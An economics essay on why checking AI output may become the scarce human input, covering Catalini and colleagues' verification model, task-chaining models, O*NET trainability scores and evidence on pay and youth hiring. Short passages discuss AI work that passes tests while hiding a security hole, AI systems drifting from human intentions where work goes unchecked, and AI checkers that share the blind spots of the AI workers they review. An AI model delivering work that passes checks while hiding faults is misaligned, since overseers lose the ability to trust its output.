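The formula for spending on execution and judgment left out the cost of checking, which grows with every roster the software drafts. A manager who needs half an hour to check a roster can check 16 in an eight-hour day. If a company serving thousands of wards drafts 1,600 rosters a day, that manager leaves 99% of them unchecked. Catalini and colleagues build their model of the economy around this limit. In their model, "value" mostly means the marginal value of checking, though they also make predictions about pay.

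### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

The model gives every task two costs. The cost to automate is the cost of having AI do the task:

cost to automate = difficulty / (compute × knowledge)

A task's difficulty depends on how many hard-to-measure things affect the right answer. Knowledge includes published science and a company's private records. Doubling both compute and knowledge cuts the cost of doing a task with AI by three quarters. Firms hand a task to AI once this cost drops below the wage of the person who would otherwise do it.

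The cost to verify is the cost of having a person find out whether the result is right:

cost to verify = hourly wage × feedback delay / experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes to find out whether a result is right, which is milliseconds for some programming errors and years for an investment. Experience reduces the cost of checking because a veteran can often predict an outcome without waiting for it. Firms pay for a check only if it costs less than their verification budget, the most they would spend to know that the result is right.

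For a manager who earns $50 an hour and has an experience score of 10 (an invented figure), checking a roster costs $5 if a mistake shows up after an hour. Checking whether new rosters stop nurses resigning over the next two years involves a delay of 17,520 hours and costs $87,600, even if the manager spends only an afternoon counting resignations. Catalini and colleagues charge for the whole delay because the checker remains responsible for the outcome until it arrives. But an insurer would price that responsibility by how likely a failure is and how much damage it would do. The formula includes neither, so it is more useful for ranking checks than for pricing them.

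Hiring a more experienced checker doesn't always make checking cheaper. If a manager with twice the experience works twice as fast but earns 2.8 times as much, each check costs 40% more. Catalini and colleagues expect this to happen where expertise is scarce, which would make some checks unaffordable even though somebody could do them.

They also expect experience to run out. People learn to judge rosters partly by drafting them, so automating the drafting removes the practice that produces future checkers. In the simple version of the model, long-run experience equals practice time divided by the rate at which skills fade. If practice falls by three-quarters and no simulated practice replaces it, experience eventually falls by the same proportion. At an unchanged wage, each check then costs four times as much. But if pay followed the steep pattern in the last paragraph, less experienced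 checkers would be so much cheaper that the cost of a check would halve. A shortage of experienced people would probably push up their pay, which supports the paper's prediction, but the model takes the wage as given.

### Four zones of work

The two costs sort tasks into four zones, and a roster project has parts in all of them:

| Zone | Is it cheap for AI to do? | Is it affordable to check? | Part of the roster project |
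|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Yes | Yes | Filling in the grid under written rules |
| Runaway Risk Zone | Yes | No | Writing a two-year staffing plan to reduce resignations |
| Human Artisan Zone | No | Yes | Persuading a tired nurse to cover Saturday |
| Pure Tacit Zone | No | No | Deciding whether to fix rosters or raise pay |

The borders between the zones move as costs change. If an AI system learned to negotiate with nurses, the Saturday request would move into the Safe Industrial Zone, because the nurse answers at once.

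Firms still automate work in the Runaway Risk Zone when they can't afford the checks, because the savings are immediate, while the failures come later and may hurt somebody else. Catalini and colleagues call this damage a "Trojan Horse" externality. One of their examples is software that passes all its tests but contains a security hole that nobody notices until something triggers it.

The verifiable share is the share of tasks in the Safe Industrial Zone. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check. Suppose a hospital has ten tasks. AI can do six cheaply, people can afford to check seven, and four meet both conditions. The verifiable share is 40%, and the gap is 60% minus 70%, or −10%. The negative gap looks safe even though two of the tasks are cheap to automate and too expensive to check.

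Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and say that tasks like those two are the real source of risk. They use the gap anyway because it matches the unchecked share once AI can do every task cheaply. Before then, the gap can be misleading. In their equation for alignment (how closely AI systems follow what people want), systems drift from human intentions only when the gap is positive, so this hospital would have no drift despite its two unchecked tasks.

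### Why they expect checking to outlast judgment

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb treat opportunity judgment and payoff judgment as the scarce human inputs. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to learn both. It could find opportunities by searching combinations of existing ideas and choose actions by simulating their consequences. In an interview for Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini calls scope, taste and judgment "mostly cope" when people cite them as protection from AI.

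Checking lasts longer, in their view, because people can recognize good work without being able to write down what makes it good. A manager may know a good roster on sight but be unable to write that knowledge into a contract or a scoring program. The manager then has to look at every roster personally, which is feasible with one AI system but not with a hundred, because the manager's time is fixed.

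This argument requires AI to become good at knowing what to do while remaining untrustworthy at telling whether somebody has done it well. That combination is odd, because a system that knows which roster would best serve a ward could use the same knowledge to check other systems' rosters. The paper answers that AI checkers share the mistakes of AI workers, so its case that checking is scarcer than judgment depends heavily on how often they do.

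The two camps are also closer than their terms suggest. Deciding whether a roster serves the ward when no written rule settles the matter is judgment in the ordinary sense, and it is most of what Catalini and colleagues mean by unmeasured verification. Catalini also told Farsight that some fields escape measurement, including frontier research, where progress depends on thinking of the right experiment, and work that defines what is worth doing. This work also consists of problem choice and judgment.

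### How much the model assumes

Catalini and colleagues claim that value moves to work that nobody has yet learned to measure. This is partly true by definition, because in their model a check counts as execution rather than verification as soon as it is measurable. A head nurse who reads rosters looking for missing rest days is doing unmeasured work. Once the hospital installs software that does the same thing, that check counts as execution, and whatever the nurse still does counts as verification. The claim would still hold if software took over nine-tenths of the nurse's checks. The model doesn't estimate how much unmeasured work remains or how fast it shrinks, though evidence could show both.

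The model also fixes how income is split. It combines the two kinds of work in a standard form called Cobb-Douglas:

effective labor = U^(1−a) × M^a

U is unmeasured work (hours multiplied by experience), M is measured work by people and AI, and a is a constant between 0 and 1. This form sets the elasticity of substitution between U and M at 1. If each input earns its marginal value, measured work always receives a share a of the income from labor, and unmeasured work receives the rest.

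If a is 0.8, measured work starts with the same 80% share as execution in the roster job. If AI then multiplies the amount of measured work by 100, effective labor rises by a factor of 100^0.8, or about 40. The marginal value of an hour of unmeasured work rises by the same factor, but unmeasured work's share of income stays at 20%. Catalini and colleagues call the two inputs complements, which is right in the loose sense that more of one makes the other more productive. But unmeasured work's share of income would grow only if the elasticity of substitution between them were below 1.

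Unmeasured work's share of *wages* can grow, though. In the model, people and verified AI systems are interchangeable at measured work, which receives 80% of income. If AI supplies 99% of that work, the people doing the rest receive only 0.8% of income. The people doing unmeasured work still receive 20%, which is 96% of all wages. The income that measured workers lose goes to the owners of AI systems. This calculation holds *a* fixed, but *a* should rise as software takes over more checks, and that would shrink the unmeasured share.

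Another strong assumption in the model is that AI work adds nothing to output if nobody checks it, because measured work includes AI labor only after multiplying it by the verifiable share. Wu put this on a slide as "Unchecked work isn't value, it's (hidden) debt". But if a company sends out 100 unchecked rosters and 95 are fine, 95 wards have good rosters. Giving unchecked work no value may be reasonable for a nuclear plant, where one hidden fault could outweigh every success. It is a poor description of work whose mistakes do little harm and are quickly noticed, and it makes checking a bottleneck by assumption.

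Better evidence for a human bottleneck comes from software development. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined records of AI use with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimate that three successive generations of AI tools raised commits, or saved changes to code, by a cumulative 40%, 140% and 180%. The estimated gains corresponding to the 180% figure were only 50% for projects and 30% for releases.

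Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This estimate is closer to the elasticity used in the spending formula than estimates for labor and capital are, and it is well below the value of 1 that Catalini and colleagues assume. If 0.25 also held between execution and judgment, a hundredfold fall in the price of execution would raise judgment's share of spending from 20% to 89%.

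But besides checking code, people who make software also choose features, fix designs and get releases approved. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four major marketplaces but no increase in total use. Extra reviewers would not increase use if the shortage were of ideas that customers wanted.

### Somebody has to pay for the check

A shortage of checking raises checkers' pay only if firms pay for checking. In Catalini and colleagues' model, a firm weighs the cost of checking against the damage it would have to pay for. A hospital that nurses can sue over dangerous shifts will check its rosters more carefully than one that pays nothing when nurses are exhausted. As liability approaches zero in the model, firms cut their verification budgets toward the minimum and use the work unchecked. Checking could therefore be very valuable to society and still be badly paid.

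Catalini told Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, that the companies that profit will be those able to understand and underwrite AI's risks. An underwriter needs good checkers and enough money to cover the failures they miss, so some of the value of checking would go to the owners of that money.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. Small changes in ability can make the worker switch abruptly from one option to another. Suppose drafting a roster takes ten hours by hand and checking AI's draft takes three. If the check finds a mistake, the worker redoes the roster. A missed mistake leads to complaints that are as bad for the worker as 30 hours of work.

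When AI is right 80% of the time, delegating with a check takes 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 5 hours on average, and delegating without one takes 0.2 × 30 = 6. When AI is right 90% of the time, delegating takes 4 hours with a check and 3 without, so the worker stops checking. The switch happens at 85%. If the checks had been perfect, a slight improvement in the AI at that point raises the share of bad rosters reaching the ward from zero to 15%.

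### Whether biology limits checking

Catalini and colleagues describe the cost to verify as "biologically bottlenecked" because it depends on human time and experience. Yet they accept that some checks, such as a computer's check of a mathematical proof, need very little of either. They also let AI do the checking, at a cost that falls as compute grows, and assume that firms use whichever checker is cheaper. Biology therefore sets no minimum cost, so the question becomes how reliable the cheap checks are.

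The paper's reply is that an AI checker and an AI worker with the same design and similar training share blind spots. Suppose 100 of 1,000 rosters contain a serious flaw. A checker with independent weaknesses might miss 10 of these and pass 910 rosters in total. A checker that shares the worker's weaknesses might miss 60 and pass 960. The hospital would see a higher pass rate from the worse checker and might well take it as a sign of better rosters.

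In the model, this problem multiplies the rate at which AI systems drift from human intentions. Catalini and colleagues assume the multiplier is much larger than 1 but don't estimate it. It surely varies with the checker. A validator that counts missing rest days doesn't share a language model's tendencies, although it will repeat any mistake in the written rules.

A hospital could also measure an AI checker's reliability by adding 200 rosters with known flaws to the ones it checks. Preparing them takes the same human effort whether the checker reads a thousand rosters or a million. The test can't show whether the checker would catch kinds of flaws that nobody thought to include, so the paper's reply is strongest for failures that people have never seen.

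Whether checking stays difficult also depends on why it is difficult now. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) argues that if a check is difficult only because nobody has invested in tools for it, it should get easier as the tools improve. Better software might quickly show a manager which shifts changed and why, but the manager would still have to wait until next year to see how many people resign.

Experts' corrections can help build those tools. Catalini and colleagues describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts who correct AI's work produce the data that later allows AI to replace them. In their model, this mainly explains why doing the work gets cheaper. But they also say that good records of past failures make checking quicker, so the same data could reduce the cost of both doing the work and checking it.

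Catalini goes further in the Farsight interview, saying that the right tools, data and prices for risk would turn verification from an infinite biological problem into a finite economic and technological one. If so, checking stays scarce only while AI's output grows faster than the capacity to check it. The model assumes that output will grow faster, because compute can grow much faster than human experience. A large enough improvement in checking tools would reverse the result.

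### Checking only the end of a chain

Firms can also check AI's work less often. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, by Demirer, who co-wrote the GitHub study, and four other researchers, models when this is worthwhile. It treats a job as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, check AI's attempt at it, or let AI do several steps in a row and check only the last result. If that result fails, AI repeats the whole chain until it succeeds.

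The expected human time for a chain of steps is the time for one check divided by the probability that every step succeeds. Suppose AI reads nurses' emailed requests, predicts patient numbers, drafts the grid and writes each nurse's schedule. It succeeds at each step 95% of the time, and each check takes two hours, including giving instructions.

- With a check after every step, the expected time is 4 × 2 / 0.95 = 8.4 hours.
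- With one check at the end, it is 2 / 0.95^4 = 2.5 hours.

The whole chain fails about 19% of the time, compared with 5% for a single step. That matters little here because each failure adds only one more two-hour check, and the model leaves out AI time. But if each step succeeded less than 63% of the time, a single check at the end would take more human time than four separate ones.

The model also assumes that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step alone. In this example, the chain would keep its advantage even if the final check took much longer, up to 6.9 hours. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* notes that chaining can still save time when longer chains take longer to check, if the extra checking takes less time than handling the added step separately.

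The saving is real only if the final check reveals errors from earlier steps. Suppose the manager can spot any mistake in the grid or the schedules, but can't tell from them that AI misread an email or predicted too few patients. Fewer chains now fail the check, so the expected time drops to 2 / 0.95^2 = 2.2 hours, but almost 10% of the accepted rosters contain a hidden error. Repeating the chain must also give AI a fresh chance of success, which it doesn't if AI misreads an ambiguous email the same way every time.

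*The Last Human Gate* (Canale, 2026) has data on how errors build up. AI models reviewed 300 invented company projects, each of which had to go through a series of reviews such as legal and security. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 94.98% of individual reviews correctly, but it got every review right on only 76.92% of projects. There were 1,700 reviews in all, or about 5.7 per project, so multiplying the probabilities as if errors were independent gives about 75%, which is close to the observed rate.

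The prediction is less accurate for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, which completed 74.18% of reviews and 24.67% of projects correctly, when the predicted figure for projects was about 18%. Its errors may have clustered in the same projects, and differences in the number of reviews per project would also raise the share of projects completed correctly. An ordinary program given the rules and facts in structured form passed all 1,700 reviews, so the tasks were highly checkable.

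Canale also points out that automating most cases can increase the total work people do. For example, 100 reviews might take people 100 hours, with half of that time spent on the 20 hardest cases. If AI takes over the other 80, people still spend 50 hours on the hard cases. They also spend 40 hours checking the AI's reviews, at half an hour each, and 15 hours maintaining the system, which brings the total to 105 hours.

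### When AI gets a step that people do better

A chain can include a step that a person would do better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* gives an example with three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Time per AI check | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and AI the third. Step 2, for instance, takes 6 units of time by hand but 3.5 / 0.3 = 11.7 with AI. This arrangement takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 in total. If AI does all three steps and a person checks only the last, the expected time is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6.

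AI does the middle step even though it fails at it 70% of the time. If a person did that step instead, the chain would break, and somebody would have to do or check the expensive first step. People may therefore lose part of a job to AI even when they are better at it.

However, the example works only because the last check exposes failures in the middle. If step 2 were deciding whether parents should have first claim on Christmas leave, inspecting the finished schedules would not show whether AI had decided well. Chaining therefore threatens work in the Human Artisan Zone (hard for AI but easy to check) more than it threatens hard-to-verify work.

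The two models also make different predictions about checkers' pay. Catalini and colleagues expect high pay for experienced checkers, at least where failures are expensive for the firm. In the long-run version of the chaining model, wages depend on the skills a job requires, and a chain requires only the skill to check its last step. A firm might therefore give the job to someone less skilled than the people who used to do the work. Which prediction fits better probably depends on what is being checked. Confirming that a staffing grid has enough nurses takes less expertise than noticing that a plausible staffing plan will fail in winter.

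### Three tests of the chaining model

To test the model, Demirer and the other researchers needed to know which steps AI could do, which ones people used it for, and the order of the steps. They started with O\*NET, a US government database that lists about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 occupations. Human raters had already judged which tasks AI could speed up, and Anthropic's data showed which ones people brought to Claude.

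O\*NET doesn't put tasks in order, so the study used a language model to order them. It also used a catalog of 525 groups of business processes, with 13,482 steps in an order that practitioners had recorded. The information about AI for those steps had to come from the most similar O\*NET task, and many steps had no match.

The model predicts that the steps AI does will come in unbroken runs. The average run was 1.45 steps in O\*NET and 1.16 in the business processes. Both averages were higher than those the researchers got by randomly shuffling the data 1,000 times in each of two ways. But a run can be a single step, and an average of 1.45 means at least 55% of the O\*NET runs were.

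The model also predicts that AI is more likely to do a step if it does the neighboring steps. The researchers compared 10,708 O\*NET tasks, grouping similar ones from different occupations. AI was 11 percentage points more likely to do a step when it also did the step immediately before or after. Overall, AI did about 13% of O\*NET tasks. The difference fell to between 4 and 6 points when the researchers compared tasks within the same family of occupations or the same kind of activity. In those stricter comparisons, AI's use in steps two places away had no detectable association with its use in a given step.

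The third prediction concerns how scattered the steps AI does well are. The paper's example is a job with two steps AI does fairly well and two it does badly. When the two kinds of step alternate, doing everything by hand is fastest and takes 28 units of time. When the two steps AI does well are next to each other, AI can do both with one check, and the total falls to 24.2.

In the business processes, a one standard deviation increase in scattering was associated with a 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviation decrease in the share of steps done by AI, after accounting for how many steps AI could do. In O\*NET, the estimates ranged from −0.01 to −0.09 and were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers suggest that the effect appears only where the order of steps is reliable. That is plausible, but the business processes also cover a much narrower range of work.

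The researchers describe all three results as associations, not causal effects. Neighboring steps are often similar, like drafting and editing a letter, so people might use AI for both without trying to save a check. The comparisons within the same kind of activity reduce this problem but can't eliminate it. The data also don't show when people checked AI's work. Someone who checked every result before moving on would produce the same runs of AI steps as someone who checked only at the end.

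## How much labor is checkable, and whether pay follows

O\*NET, the task database used in those tests, also allows a rough estimate of how much of today's work is checkable. If most of it is, the founders of Mechanize are right about the size of their market. If hard-to-check work already pays better, that is some evidence for the opposing view. "Value" here means pay, per worker or in total.

### The case that most labor is checkable

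Most of a working day goes into producing something that another person in the same job could accept or reject, such as an invoice, a lesson plan or a repaired pump. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) used a language model to score all 19,265 task statements in one edition of O\*NET by how much each involves producing work rather than judging it. Production averages 68% across all occupations and 62% in white-collar ones.

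An imperfect check can also be good enough to train an AI system. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers graded AI's attempts at more than 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations. They gave over 17,000 grades on a nine-point scale, where a seven meant that a manager would accept the work without edits as minimally sufficient. About 60% of the attempts scored seven or more, ranging from 47% in legal work to 73% for the text-based tasks in installation, maintenance and repair. So people can grade a great deal of office work, and AI already does much of it passably.

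People often can't explain how they do a task, but that may be less of an obstacle to automating it than it used to be. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, argue that AI can now learn unwritten rules from examples. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, cite news reports that Meta has begun collecting such examples by recording employees' mouse movements and keystrokes, and that OpenAI expects AI systems to train on recordings of professionals' daily work throughout the economy.

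Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil of Mechanize and Foody of Mercor hold versions of this view, and so does OpenAI, according to those reports. All three companies benefit if investors believe that nearly any job can become a training environment. But they know more than most economists about which tasks are good for training models, so their financial interest isn't a reason to dismiss their view.

The grades that Mertens and colleagues collected come from a more neutral source, although a technology company paid for part of the research. But the graders gave their opinions of documents without seeing what happened when the documents were used. A legal memo can satisfy an experienced lawyer even if the case is later lost.

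### Scoring 17,951 tasks

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink come closest to a direct count of checkable tasks. They had an AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, score each of 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations on how feasible it would be to build a software environment in which AI could learn the task by reinforcement learning. The model used a scoring guide that the researchers had developed with reinforcement learning specialists, and it returned valid scores for 17,893 tasks.

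The model first decided whether each task needs a physical body. It put 43.9% of the scored tasks in that group, and they received an index of zero. The other 10,045 tasks each got eight scores from 1 to 10, where 10 is ideal for training:

| Dimension | What a high score means | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Output tangibility | The work leaves a result that someone can grade by itself | 6.6 |
| Tool access | AI can do the task through text, code or programming interfaces | 6.6 |
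| Feedback | Signals about performance are frequent and specific | 5.9 |
| Observability | The relevant information exists in digital form | 5.8 |
| Simulability | Software can copy the setting cheaply | 5.6 |
| Decision depth | The task needs few decisions in sequence | 5.4 |
| Verification | A program can settle whether the result is right | 5.2 |
| Variability | One instance of the task is much like the next | 4.4 |

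The index for a task is the average of its eight scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

index = (average score − 1) / 9 × 100

Non-physical tasks score 52.0 on average. An occupation's index is the average of its task scores, weighted by importance. Data entry keyers score highest at 76.1, followed by proofreaders at 75.5 and payroll clerks at 75.2. Forty-seven occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, score zero because all their scored tasks are physical.

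Verification has the second-lowest average of the eight dimensions. A score of 1 means the work leaves nothing to inspect and only rare experts can judge it, and they disagree. A score of 10 means a program can check the work completely. The quartiles are 3, 5 and 7, so at least a quarter of the non-physical tasks score 7 or more.

If a score of 7 or more counts as fairly easy to verify, then between 14% and 28% of the scored O\*NET tasks are both non-physical and fairly easy to verify. The lower limit is a quarter of the 10,045 non-physical tasks, or about 2,511, because at least a quarter score 7 or more. The upper limit is half of the non-physical tasks, because at least half score 5 or less.

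That is far from "most labor", but the estimate leaves out physical work. Physical tasks score zero because software environments can't contain them, even though many are easy to check. A cook can see at a glance whether a plate is clean. A stone wall that takes days to build can be tested with a level in minutes, although the level won't reveal bad mortar. If every physical task were easy to check, the checkable share of tasks would be between 58% and 72%. The claim that most tasks are checkable therefore depends largely on manual work.

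### What the scores can't show

A high index doesn't guarantee that a task is easy to verify. A task that scores 2 on verification and 7 on everything else has an index of 60, well above average. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink weight the dimensions equally on the grounds that a task that can be verified but not simulated is no better for training than one that can be simulated but not verified. But if either weakness is enough to prevent training, multiplying the scores, as the O-ring model does, would make more sense than averaging them. In practice, most of the dimensions rise and fall together, which makes this less of a problem.

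Two other AI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, produced almost the same ranking of occupations, with correlations of about 0.97. This shows that the scoring is consistent, but three language models could easily make the same mistakes about what a microbiologist's work involves. The models were also instructed to count training methods that might plausibly exist within five years, so the scores are partly forecasts.

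Gan's study shows how much people can disagree about such ratings. Four people independently scored 200 O\*NET tasks from 0 (judging work) to 100 (producing it), and two people's scores for the same task differed by 24 points on average. The language model's scores were closer to the group's average than a typical person's were, but there is no outside standard for checking whether the group was right. Gan didn't ask about verification, and people may disagree less about it, but it would still be unwise to treat the 14% figure as precise.

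Nor is 14% of tasks necessarily 14% of working hours, because O\*NET asks workers how often they do a task but not how long it takes. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) estimates time shares by assuming that every occurrence of every task in a job takes equally long. By this estimate, the three biggest tasks in an occupation account for about 31% of its labor on average, so a simple count of tasks underweights a job's main tasks.

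Their assumption can also be badly wrong. Suppose a ward manager only approves leave requests, which takes five minutes every working day (about 22 hours a year), and writes the annual staffing plan, which takes 80 hours. The plan is half the job if the two tasks count equally, 0.4% if they are weighted by how often they occur, and 79% if they are weighted by hours. Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their method may underweight long, infrequent work. Choosing which problem to solve is often work of that kind. For example, a hospital may decide only once a year whether to fix its rosters or raise pay.

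Bouquet and Sheffi find that the tasks language models could speed up with additional software make up about 42% of employment but 52% of the wage bill, because these tasks are more common in well-paid jobs. A forecast based on the $18 trillion in US wages requires the share of wages paid for checkable work, and neither 14% of tasks nor 42% of employment is that share.

The share of work that anyone can prove correct could be far below 14%. The scoring instructions give credit for rubrics and AI judges, so a task can score 7 when no one could prove its output correct. Even a task that scores 10 may have only a test that catches the expected mistakes.

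Task lists also leave out some of the work. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O\*NET System*, reviewed 19 studies and concluded that measures built only on tasks may overstate AI's effect on occupations. These measures miss what psychologists call contextual and adaptive performance, such as helping a colleague or coping when plans fail. A nurse who calms a frightened trainee is doing useful work that may not appear on any task list. That work is also hard to check, because nobody has written down what a good result is.

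### Whether trainable work pays less

If value were already concentrated in hard-to-verify work, better-paid jobs should be harder to train AI to do. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink tested the relationship with 94.5 million US job records from November 2025, supplied by the workforce data company Revelio Labs:

| Group | Average index |
|---|---|
| Lowest-paid tenth | 34.2 |
| Eighth tenth | 42.7 |
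| Highest-paid tenth | 39.0 |
| Entry-level | 37.0 |
| Mid-level | 42.9 |
| Executive | 34.2 |

The index peaks among fairly well-paid, mid-career workers and is lower at both ends. The pattern is nearly the same in records from October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, so AI did not create it.

The lowest-paid and highest-paid workers probably score low for different reasons. Many low-paid jobs are physical, and physical tasks score zero however easy they are to inspect. Executives do little physical work, so their low score has more to do with judgment. But the highest-paid tenth scores only 3.7 points below the peak and still above the lowest-paid tenth, so on these figures the best-paid workers are not especially safe.

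Salary has no clear association with the index once seniority is held fixed. Doubling an occupation's average salary is associated with an index 1.7 points lower, or 1.8 points higher within broad occupational groups, but neither result is statistically distinguishable from zero. Seniority keeps its hump-shaped relationship with the index in both comparisons. But senior people usually earn more, so holding seniority fixed may remove some of the pay differences that a premium for judgment would produce.

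One comparison in the same study appears to show that work requiring judgment pays more. Chief executives, musicians and microbiologists are among the occupations that score above the median for general exposure to language models but below it for trainability. Workers in this group earned $122,970 on average in 2022, compared with $93,783 for all workers in the data. But 46% of them were chief executives, so the gap mostly reflects chief executives' pay. Microbiologists also score low on trainability partly because they handle samples, not because nobody can check their results.

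Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, found a clearer link between pay and tacit knowledge, or know-how that people struggle to put into words. Three AI models scored about 19,000 O\*NET tasks on four features, including tacit knowledge. By these scores, better-paid occupations rely more on tacit knowledge.

Part of that result comes from how the models were told to score tasks. The models had to consider whether entry-level workers typically do a task or whether it takes years of training and seniority. Senior people earn more in most occupations, so a measure of tacit knowledge based partly on seniority would rise with pay even if employers paid nothing extra for that knowledge.

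Tacit skill can also produce work that is easy to check. A salesperson may be unable to explain how they read customers, but their monthly sales are easy to count. Under Wei's and Karpathy's conditions, AI can train on such work through trial and error. Tacit knowledge protects a job from this kind of training only when it is knowledge of what counts as a good result, and Schaal's scores don't separate that from knowledge of how to produce one.

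### Jobs that judge and jobs that produce

Gan's scores can be used to compare occupations that mostly produce work with those that mostly judge it. Among white-collar occupations, an execution share one standard deviation (9 percentage points) higher was associated with about 6% less employment growth between 2019 and 2025, after controlling for how routine the work is, how much of it AI can do and how sensitive it is to interest rates. This shift in employment toward judging is what the judgment camp would expect.

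But the same pattern appears in every period Gan examined since 2012, with no detectable change after ChatGPT's release. It also mostly reflects differences between broad families of occupations, such as management and office support. Within a family, the 6% difference shrinks to about 1% and is no longer statistically significant. Growing demand for healthcare and education would explain much of this without any special premium on judgment.

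Pay moved the other way, with average wages growing about 1% *more* over the six years in occupations with an execution share one standard deviation higher. One of several possible reasons Gan lists is that low-paid workers left first. If five clerks earn $40,000 and five earn $60,000, and three of the lower-paid clerks leave, the average rises from $50,000 to about $54,300 even though nobody got a raise. Average wages for an occupation don't show whether this happened or employers became willing to pay more for the same work.

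Some evaluation work is easy to verify. Gan classifies proofreaders as evaluators, yet they rank second of 894 occupations on the trainability index, and a program can check most of their corrections against a list of planted errors. Gan classifies surgery as execution, though its results may take months to appear. The growth of evaluation jobs is therefore only indirect evidence about hard-to-verify work.

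### Fewer young workers, little change in pay

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks US employment through June 2026 using records from the payroll processor ADP. It divides occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. From November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

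The declines in employment came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not start leaving or losing their jobs more often. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. In occupations where people mainly use AI to assist their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially among experienced workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over the "checkable, process-intensive tasks" that used to justify hiring beginners. They measured how much occupations rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks, and on tacit knowledge, which comes with practice. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on codified knowledge, while experienced workers' employment grew faster in those that rely more on tacit knowledge. Only the second result holds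 after they adjust for how many workers in an occupation went to college.

The same adjustment also weakens the main finding. In a sample of firms that reaches back to 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth before the adjustment, and by 9 points after it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that either number could be the better one, because AI may harm graduates' prospects by substituting for what colleges teach. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. For 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the payroll sample but 2 points in the American Community Survey, a national government survey, where it was too small to distinguish from zero.

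In this study, a task is exposed if a language model could greatly reduce the time it takes, which is different from being checkable. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink compared the same exposure measure with their trainability index. The correlation is 0.91 across all tasks, mainly because both measures give physical work low scores, but only 0.38 across non-physical tasks. The study therefore shows that hiring of young people has fallen where AI is useful, but it gives much less evidence about whether checkability is the reason.

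The payroll data show little sign that experienced workers in exposed jobs are getting larger raises, as they might if scarce judgment were becoming more valuable. Starting pay for older hires grew slightly faster in exposed jobs, but among people who stayed with the same employer, pay grew more slowly in exposed jobs than in others. The records include only base salary, so a premium paid in bonuses or shares would not show up.

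### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

Autor and Thompson explain why automation can raise pay in one job and lower it in a similar one. About 40 years ago, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine record-keeping that computers were about to take over. Accounting clerks' wages then rose 39% while their employment fell 32%. Inventory clerks' wages fell 13% while their employment grew 175%.

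The difference lies in which tasks computers took over. Accounting software did the filing and simple arithmetic and left people to reconcile difficult accounts. Fewer people could do that work, so it paid better. Inventory systems and handheld scanners did the tracking and pricing, which had required training, and pay fell because more people could do the remaining work of counting and stocking shelves.

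Autor and Thompson found the same relationship across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured the expertise a task requires by how specialized the vocabulary in its description is. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%, and its employment tended to fall because fewer people qualified.

Whether accounting clerks or inventory clerks gained value depends on whether value means pay per worker or total pay. Each remaining accounting clerk earned more, but total pay for the group fell by about 5% (1.39 × 0.68 = 0.95). Total pay for inventory clerks more than doubled (0.87 × 2.75 = 2.39), although each of them earned less.

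Expertise is also different from difficulty of verification, which is a problem for the view that value moves to whatever AI can't check. When AI takes over a job's checkable tasks, pay for the remaining tasks rises only if they require more expertise than the ones it took over. Diagnosis is among a doctor's most expert tasks, and a later test or operation can often confirm it. If AI diagnoses well, Autor and Thompson expect doctors' wages to fall and nurse practitioners to take on work that only doctors do now. The remaining work would include comforting patients, which is hard to check but which many more people can do.

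Autor and Thompson expect AI to raise senior software engineers' pay by taking over their simpler tasks. They also expect it to take over junior engineers' most expert task, writing working code. This would lower junior pay but might increase junior employment, because people could enter the field with less training. So far, payroll data show the opposite. Hiring of young workers in exposed jobs has fallen, and young developers' base pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' after ChatGPT's release, though the gap has since narrowed. Employers may need less of the work that beginners do, an effect that Autor and Thompson treat separately from expertise.

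### Ten people instead of thirty-five

Jason Furman chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which had a staff of about 35, from 2013 to early 2017. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026), he estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council did then. He was also a junior staff member there in the 1990s, and thinks AI under senior direction could do 95% of that job. The other 5% was looking after the economist Joseph Stiglitz on trips.

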